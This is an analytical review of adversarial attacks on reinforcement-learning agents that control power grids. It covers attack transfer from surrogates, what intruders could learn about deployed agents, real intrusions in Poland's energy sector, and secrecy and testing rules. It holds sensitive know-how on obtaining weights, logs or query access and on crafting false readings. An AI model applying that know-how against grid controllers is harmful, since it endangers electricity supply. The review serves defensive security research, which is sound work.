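Weak points in the grid best explain the outage results. Pan and colleagues tried to harden the KAIST agent by training it against different outages. After training against the learned adversary, the agent survived random outages for 308 steps instead of 65, and weighted random outages for 419 instead of 44. This training should have helped much less with other outages if the adversary had merely exploited a quirk of the agent. Training against random outages reduced survival against the learned adversary from 46 steps to 24.

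A difficult outage can easily be mistaken for one that no agent could survive, as a case Marot and colleagues describe from the second contest of 2020 shows. An opponent cut a very high voltage line at six in the morning, and its power moved onto smaller lines with little spare capacity. Only one of the agents they compared survived the attack. It took 20 actions in four hours, some of them in sequences of three to five that the organizers considered superhuman. If only the other agents had been tested, the attack would have seemed to transfer perfectly, and it would have looked as if no controller could keep the grid running without that line.

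Shared inputs explain little of why the line-outage attack transferred from the KAIST agent to the NANYANG agent. Pan and colleagues gave their adversary the same rescaled view of the grid as the KAIST agent, which may have made KAIST's responses easier to learn. But the adversary cuts lines and doesn't tamper with the NANYANG agent's inputs, so the shared scaling can't explain why the attack also worked on NANYANG.

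The other grid studies didn't test transfer, but a measure used by Tjhay and colleagues could help assess it. For each reading, they calculated how often an unusually large change coincided with a change in the agent's action. The rate was especially high for line flows and the load at substation 9. Repeating this for several agents would show whether they depend on the same readings, as a surrogate and its target must for an attack to transfer.

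### Transfer in games and robots

Much of this work follows Huang and colleagues' 2017 study of game-playing agents. They trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms, using five random initializations for each combination, and kept up to three of the best agents from each. They attacked each agent using its own weights, another agent trained with the same algorithm, or an agent trained with a different algorithm. Attacks using the agent's own weights did the most damage and those using a different algorithm did the least, but in most games even the latter significantly reduced the agent's performance.

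The drop nearly disappeared when the limit applied to the total change instead of the change to each pixel, which let the attack alter a few pixels a lot. Under that limit, attacks built on a different algorithm did nearly as much damage in most cases as attacks that used the victim's weights. In one Pong example, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one. Any competent Pong agent has to follow the ball, so it isn't surprising that a fake one would fool several agents. JSMA also transferred well between load-shedding agents, which fits the same pattern.

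Xiong and colleagues measured transfer between robot controllers by collecting states from which one controller would fail and counting how many also made another fail. For a four-legged robot, more than 78 per cent of the states that made one controller fail also made each of the others fail. For HalfCheetah, the states that made the SAC controller fail rarely did so for any other controller.

In their results for Hopper, a one-legged robot, 98 per cent of the states that made the PPO controller fail also made A2C fail, but only 13 per cent of the states that made A2C fail did the same to PPO. Similarity between the controllers can't alone explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. PPO was probably more robust and failed mainly in states that were hard for any controller. Tests with random disturbances support this explanation, since PPO failed in 0.41 per cent of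 them and A2C in 1.29 per cent.

This resembles the grid outage results, where an adversary trained against a stronger agent transferred better. A single transfer ratio therefore depends on which agent is stronger, so researchers need to test transfer in both directions before concluding that two agents share a weakness.

Xiong and colleagues changed the robot's actual state, so their attacks resemble outages more than false readings. They acknowledge that some of these states may be unrecoverable under any controller, for example when the robot has too much forward momentum to avoid falling. Attacks that produce such states would transfer to every controller, as would an outage that no agent could survive.

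More recent work mostly lowers the amount of access an attacker needs. In Fan and colleagues' 2026 experiments, recordings from a different controller worked about as well as the victim's own. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Peng, Zheng and colleagues trained bystanders that take no part in the victim's task and affect the victim only through their shared surroundings. The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's rewards. The bystanders cut the victims' win rate by 87 to 96 per cent in four StarCraft II scenarios, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two driving scenarios.

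These results cover a range of tasks, but they don't show that a bystander trained against one victim would defeat another. The attack also required a lot of training. On one map, it took two million simulated episodes, even with a reward model that Peng and colleagues designed to speed up learning.

### The surrogate usually learns on the right grid

In nearly all of these experiments, the surrogate and the victim trained in the same simulator. Wan and colleagues used one 39-bus grid for all their agents, and Pan and colleagues used one contest grid for each transfer test. Huang and colleagues explicitly assumed that the attacker had the training environment.

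The battery surrogate didn't need a simulator, but the weather and prices in the attacker's log were probably the same as those during the attack, because Broda-Milian and colleagues mention that CityLearn replays mostly the same data in every run. A real attacker wouldn't have this advantage, since the log would come from an earlier year with different weather.

Errors in the attacker's model would probably affect the three kinds of transfer differently. Attacks that rely on shared boundaries might survive small errors, because any sensible agent should respond to an overloaded line even if the attacker has the line's limit slightly wrong. Attacks that rely on shared inputs could fail completely if the attacker guesses the wrong scale or mixes up two measurements. For outages, one line missing from the model could make the wrong part of the grid look critical.

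Researchers could extend the test proposed earlier for load-shedding agents, in which the surrogate is trained on an altered grid, by making the changes in stages. They might start with a different year of demand, then change the line limits, and finally remove a line. If the transfer ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the published results would be a fair guide to the risk. If it fell to 0.2 after the first change, the results would mostly apply to attackers who already have an excellent copy of the grid.

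### One victim, one budget, one objective

To measure how much an attacker's knowledge helps, an experiment has to vary only that knowledge. The load-shedding agents would suit this well. They read few quantities, so finite differences take little computation in simulation, and any attacker could choose "shed no load" as an objective.

Three attackers would run the same number of PGD steps on the same readings, within the same budget. One would compute the gradient from the victim's weights, one from a surrogate, and one from queries. A fourth set of runs would randomly move each reading up or down by the full budget. The controller that never sheds load would again be a useful baseline.

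The experiment should cover several budgets, since results in TORCS and HalfCheetah show that attackers can differ at one budget and be nearly equal at twice that budget. It should also vary the number of queries and plot damage against it, because with enough queries, finite differences recover almost the same gradient as the weights provide. For the surrogate, researchers could compare an imitator trained on logs with agents trained using the victim's algorithm and agents trained using other algorithms, with several random seeds for each.

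The transfer ratio needs a correction for the damage that random changes would do anyway. If L is the reward lost, the share of the informed attacker's advantage that survives is

(L with surrogate − L with random changes) / (L with weights − L with random changes).

For the battery agent, random noise did almost nothing, so the ratio stays at about 0.4. For outages, the ratio uses the loss to the adversary trained against the victim instead of the loss with weights. The KAIST agent's ratio of 0.75 then becomes (97.1 − 108.8) / (129.6 − 108.8), or about −0.6. It is negative because random outages did more damage than the transferred adversary, though the exact value is only a rough guide.

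The experiment would also need many more runs than most of these studies used. Chen and colleagues' A2C agent had a standard deviation of 6.1 under attack on the 39-bus grid. With that much variation, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two attackers takes about 580 independent runs for each. Testing every attacker on the same faults and demand would reduce that number, because differences between scenarios would no longer affect the comparison.

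## What an intruder could know about a deployed agent

In the experiments, researchers gave each attacker the weights, a surrogate or a way to query the agent. An intruder would have to get one of these from a real operator, and so far few operators have a learned agent to attack.

### Which operators use learned agents

The clearest examples of reinforcement learning in grid control come from China. By 2020, State Grid's company in Jiangsu province had a prototype voltage-control agent in its control centre, according to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*. This SAC agent exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the control room's main software, and took less than 20 milliseconds to choose an action. The abstract does not make clear whether the prototype sent its actions to the equipment or only showed them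 to operators.

A newer agent in Zhejiang province issues commands itself. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a pilot on the distribution grid of Xinchang County. On 12 June 2026, solar output surged and power began to flow backwards through the local grid. The agent ended the reverse flow by ordering hydropower units to stop and changing the operating mode of five lines. The article doesn't describe the agent's limits or how operators can overrule it.

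Operators and news reports often describe a system as AI without explaining how it learns. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), for example, covers a platform that handles forecasting, dispatch and trading for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. The platform could use reinforcement learning, or it could combine ordinary forecasts with an optimizer.

Switzerland's transmission operator, Swissgrid, uses software called Optimizer Autopilot to predict imbalances between supply and demand, select the cheapest offers of balancing energy and activate them automatically, while operators regularly check the results (Swissgrid, 2026). Swissgrid's job notice, *ML & Optimization Engineer*, dates the launch to May 2025 and describes a set of connected machine-learning and optimization modules. Neither source mentions reinforcement learning. An attacker who misled the forecasts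 might make Swissgrid activate the wrong amount of energy, but the autopilot doesn't switch lines.

Most of the other tools only advise operators. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that helps operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, plan the next day's topology. The first version covers nine substations. It has about an hour in the evening to search possible topologies and narrow them down to 20 or 30 strategies for an operator to choose from. It uses search and optimization instead of a trained policy. A thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, calls GridOptions one of the first AI-based tools in transmission control rooms and notes that these tools still only assist operators.

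RTE took a similar position early on, wanting an assistant rather than an autonomous agent. Marot (2022) wrote in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* that the contest agents were still far from perfect, that operators would not trust such agents, and that the agents would not run on their own. The AI4REALNET project is now building an assistant, and Bessa planned to bring its components together on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. Britain's system operator, NESO, also expects to use topology optimization for decision support, according to its *Network Topology Optimisation*.

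| Operator | System | Method | Who acts | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Grid Jiangsu | Voltage agent, prototype | Reinforcement learning | Unclear | Algorithm and timing |
| State Grid Zhejiang | Dispatch agent, pilot | Reinforcement learning | The agent | Purpose and an example of its actions |
| Swissgrid | Optimizer Autopilot | Machine learning and optimization | The software, with regular checks | Purpose and general structure |
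| TenneT | GridOptions | Search and optimization | Operators | Algorithms and software architecture |
| RTE and TenneT, with research partners | AI4REALNET assistant, in testing | Includes reinforcement learning | Operators | Code |

If an operator has to approve each action, an attacker has to make the agent recommend something harmful that still looks reasonable. In the design that Tjhay and colleagues describe, each recommendation comes with a predicted effect and a confidence level, and the operator can ask for an explanation or simulate an alternative. These checks should catch many strange recommendations, but they are much weaker if the prediction and the simulation start from the same false readings as the agent.

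### What is public and what stays inside a utility

Anyone can download what they need to train an agent for a test grid, but much less is public about real grids and the agents that run on them.

| Knowledge | What is public | What a utility or its supplier holds | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Some contest agents | Policy trained for the real grid | White-box attack |
| Architecture and code | Research papers and open-source agents | Production settings and changes | Gray-box attack with a similar surrogate |
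| Training simulator | Grid2Op, CityLearn and others | Versions loaded with real grid data | Training a surrogate, or a learned adversary if the attacker can also run the agent |
| Grid model | Test grids and maps of real lines | Electrical properties, limits and switch positions | A more accurate surrogate and physically consistent false readings |
| Live measurements | Mostly regional or national totals | Readings from each substation | Needed for false-reading attacks of every grade |
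| Logged observations and actions | Very little | Operating archives | Gray-box attack with an imitator |
| Query channel | Open-source agents that anyone can run | The production agent | Black-box attack |

#### Weights and code

RTE shares open-source models and winning approaches from its contests, so anyone can practise white-box attacks on contest agents. Those agents' weights would be of little use for attacking a real grid, however. A topology agent's network has an input for each measurement and an output for each action on the grid it was built for, and another grid has different measurements and actions. An operator would have to train a new policy for its own grid and would have no reason to publish it.

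Stolen weights can also go out of date. The Jiangsu agent's design includes periodic training after it enters service. If a thief copied the weights in March and the operator retrained the agent in April, an attack using the old weights would no longer be truly white-box. It would rely on a surrogate, though probably a very good one.

An agent's general design is much easier to find out. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the architecture and training procedure of a voltage-control system called Grid Mind, and thanks two State Grid Jiangsu employees for their ideas. AI4REALNET plans to release all its results as open source. An attacker could use such material to train an agent of the same type as the victim, which is the gray-box attack Pan and colleagues proposed but didn't test.

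That surrogate might still be poor, because good grid agents are hard to train. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a public benchmark of standard algorithms on several test grids, the plain PPO agent had an average survival rate of 0.74 on a 14-bus grid but only 0.06 on a harder task with 36 substations. Adding simple operating rules raised the rate on the harder task to 0.29 at best. In the outage experiments, the adversary trained against the weakest agent transferred worst, so an attacker who can't train a competent surrogate may have little success. Starting from a contest winner's code would make a competent surrogate easier to build.

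#### The simulator and the grid model

A simulator becomes a copy of a particular grid only when someone loads that grid's data into it, and large operators have a lot of data to load. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, tested agents on the model used by ISO New England, which operates the transmission grid in six US states. The model has about 21,000 buses, 24,000 branches and 19,000 breakers. Even after they merged buses separated only by breakers, about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches remained.

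Computing power would be a smaller obstacle than data. Shi and colleagues trained agents for a 200-bus grid in about 25 minutes on a standard computer. They also found that the grid model didn't have to be very accurate. They trained agents on versions with errors in the lines' impedance, which affects how power divides between the lines. In one version, every line's impedance was wrong by a random amount of up to 20 per cent. The agents still controlled voltages almost perfectly on the accurate model, although the errors may have made them less effective at reducing energy losses.

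This suggests that someone with only rough electrical data might be able to train a surrogate agent that performs well on the real grid. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether false readings built on that surrogate would also fool the operator's agent. They also studied only errors that left the layout of the grid unchanged. An attacker's old map might be missing a line or an entire substation, which would probably harm a topology agent more than a voltage agent, because a topology agent's actions refer to particular busbars and lines.

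#### Measurements and logs

Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can observe publicly available grid states. Many operators publish total demand, generation by type and flows across borders, but a topology agent may read more than a thousand values from individual substations. An attacker who can alter a reading can usually see it too, but may have access to only a few substations. In most of the experiments, the attacker sees everything the agent sees. An attacker with partial information would have to guess the other inputs before computing a gradient, even with the agent's weights.

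Logs probably have more legitimate readers than weights do. Engineers use them to investigate faults and check performance, and Swissgrid's operators review and categorize the autopilot's results. This makes it more likely that copies exist outside the control room.

Even a large log of a topology agent may contain few examples of its neural network's choices. A controller that reads the grid every five minutes produces about 105,000 pairs of observations and actions a year. If a rule keeps the agent idle in 980 of every 1,000 steps, the neural network chose the action in only about 2,100 of those pairs. The rest show when the rule applies, which could help an attacker who wants to keep the agent idle.

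If an advisory tool's log records only the switching that took place, a surrogate trained on it would learn the operators' decisions, including those that went against the agent's advice. To copy the agent, the attacker would need a record of its recommendations.

#### A way to query the agent

A production agent normally receives its observations from the control room's own systems, and a utility has no obvious reason to let outsiders submit their own. An intruder who found a test copy could query it thousands of times without affecting the grid. But someone who can run a program freely can often copy it too, which would give them the weights. An intruder is more likely to have query access without the weights if the agent runs on a supplier's server or inside a locked device.

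### Four views of what attackers can get

Researchers who attack grid models disagree about which of these things an intruder could realistically obtain. Tjhay and colleagues are the most confident in utilities' security. They point out that a utility can restore its models from secured systems, which can undo tampering, but an intruder would still have any copy already stolen.

Tjhay and colleagues also argue that attackers have limited knowledge of the network's topology. They use this point to set aside attacks on the agent's commands, but it applies equally to attackers who have to train a surrogate, and even to their own learned adversary, which needs both a copy of the agent and a good grid model. If utilities keep these as secure as Tjhay and colleagues suppose, the learned adversary, which did the most damage in their study, is also the hardest attack to carry out.

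Broda-Milian and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could get an agent's weights from a stored copy without taking over the whole control system. They consider logs even easier to get, because an attacker who can reach the agent's observations would probably find historical data too. Their concern makes most sense for the kind of system they studied, where a household with far fewer resources than a utility may be responsible for securing its own battery controller.

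Chen and colleagues partly agree with Tjhay and colleagues. They accept that the model is hard to compromise directly because operators often keep a secure copy of the control algorithm. They add that suppliers treat the inner workings of many controllers, such as those in solar inverters, as trade secrets. They therefore conclude that an attacker would resort to false data, and they call their query attack realistic because it doesn't require the weights.

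This conclusion goes too far for a control-room agent. An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm may be limited to querying the agent, but the operator may not provide a way to do that. The argument is stronger for mass-produced devices. If a manufacturer sold the same learned controller to thousands of customers, an attacker could test one unit without access to a utility's systems. The results would apply to the other units as long as they all ran the same policy.

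Li and colleagues regard black-box attacks as a limited threat to power systems and describe gray-box attacks as the practical middle ground. Much of their apparent disagreement with Chen and colleagues comes from how the two teams label attacks, since both assume that an intruder can see more than the agent's final decision.

They disagree about whether heavy querying is easy to detect. Li and colleagues think it is, which is plausible for a live system that normally handles one observation every five minutes, but not for a copy running on the attacker's own computer.

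### What intruders have gathered

There seems to be no public account of an intruder attacking a learned grid agent, so these views can only be tested indirectly, against reports of how long intruders stayed in energy companies' networks and what they looked for there.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer incident response team. The report covers coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025 that hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the distribution operators but continued to generate electricity, and the plant's customers kept their heating.

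Investigators found suspicious activity at the plant from March to July 2025, and again late in the year. CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the same intruder was responsible both times, although the evidence suggested it. The intruder stole sensitive information about the organization's operations and was particularly interested in industrial control systems. The intruder searched the affected organizations' cloud services for files and emails about control systems, the modernization of their networks and technical work.

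CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) covers an attack on a smaller heat and power plant that supplies 50,000 residents. The attack shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff responded quickly, the outage was short and residents didn't lose their heating. In its announcement of the report, CERT Polska didn't say how long the intruder had been inside.

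In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, concluded in a 2016 alert that the attackers had probably carried out extensive reconnaissance of the power companies' networks first.

The Polish evidence counts against Tjhay and colleagues' reliance on attackers' ignorance. The intruder had months to look for technical documents that would help someone understand a control system. If a company had kept a description of its agent, a grid model or a file of weights among those documents, the intruder could have found it. But the stolen material isn't public, and there is no evidence that it included a usable grid model.

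Broda-Milian and colleagues' concern about logs also looks reasonable. An agent that reads the grid every five minutes would produce about 35,000 pairs of observations and actions in four months, four times as many as the battery surrogate learned from. Under the activation rule in the earlier example, the neural network would have chosen the action in about 700 of them. Those 700 might or might not be enough to imitate a topology agent.

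The Polish report provides no evidence about query access, so it supports neither Chen and colleagues' view that such access is realistic nor Li and colleagues' expectation that operators would notice it.

The case also raises a doubt about all four views, because an intruder who can already disrupt generation has little reason to study a neural network. The attackers in Poland wanted to destroy equipment and data, and didn't try to mislead control software with subtle false readings. CERT Polska judged that their access to the wind and solar farms was enough to risk disrupting generation. False readings are most useful to an attacker who can reach the sensors but not the equipment, and the reports from Poland don't describe such an attacker.

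Publicly reported intrusions are also a biased sample, since companies can report only the ones they discover. An intruder who quietly copied a few files and left might never appear in a public report.

### Rules on secrecy and testing

In North America, the main rule on secrecy is CIP-011, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's information-protection standard. It requires utilities to identify and protect information that someone could use to gain unauthorized access to important grid control systems or to threaten their security. If an agent is part of such a system, its weights, logs and input details could all qualify, but the utility must first recognize them as sensitive. The team that trained the agent may see the weights as ordinary research data, especially if it works outside the control room. The standard can't keep an algorithm secret once it has been published,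 and protecting information doesn't show how an agent would respond to false readings.

The European Union's AI Act deals with that problem more directly. Its high-risk category includes AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity. For high-risk systems, Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It separately covers confidentiality attacks, which include attempts to extract a model or its data. It may be harder to decide whether a tool that only advises operators is a safety component, although Tjhay and colleagues treat congestion management as a high-risk use.

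Article 15 doesn't specify how much a test attacker should know. A developer could test an agent against random sensor faults, a surrogate attack or a white-box attack and get very different results. Tjhay and colleagues use an international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, to choose properties to measure, such as whether an agent's output stays stable when its inputs change. They note that the standard was written mainly for classifiers and similar models and lacks performance metrics for these properties.

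Government guidance has also begun to cover AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. In December 2025, CISA and other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The risks it lists include models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. Drift also affects attack testing, because an operator who retrains an agent to keep up with a changing grid gets new weights, and the old test results may no longer apply.

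### Why security shouldn't depend on a secret design

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. An army can change a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a cipher might take years. Security engineers have since applied the same principle to other systems, assuming that an attacker will eventually learn the design because employees leave, suppliers serve several customers and documents leak.

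A neural network agent's algorithm and architecture are clearly part of its design, and for many grid agents they are already public. The weights are harder to classify, but they look more like a key because they are numbers that the operator can keep private. According to Carlini and colleagues, a secret that a defence relies on should be easy to replace, and an attacker who can query the system shouldn't be able to extract it.

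An agent's weights work less well as a secret than a cipher's key does. Changing the key makes a stolen one useless for new messages, but a thief with an agent's old weights may still have a good surrogate for the retrained agent. An operator can train a new network in hours or days, but it will have learned the same task on the same grid, so false readings that fooled the old network may also fool the new one. An attacker can also learn much of what the weights do from queries or logs, without seeing the weights themselves.

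Operators still have good reason to keep production weights secret. In the battery experiments, secrecy more than halved the damage at the same budget, and it places little burden on an operator. But an operator who relies on it needs to know what would happen if it failed, and can find out directly by testing the agent in simulation against an attacker who has its weights.

Operators could also measure how much retraining would help after a theft. They could build false readings using the old weights, try them on the retrained agent, and divide the damage by that of an attack built on the new weights. If this transfer ratio were close to 1, retraining would offer almost no protection, and operators would have to change something else, such as the measurements the agent reads or the checks on its actions.
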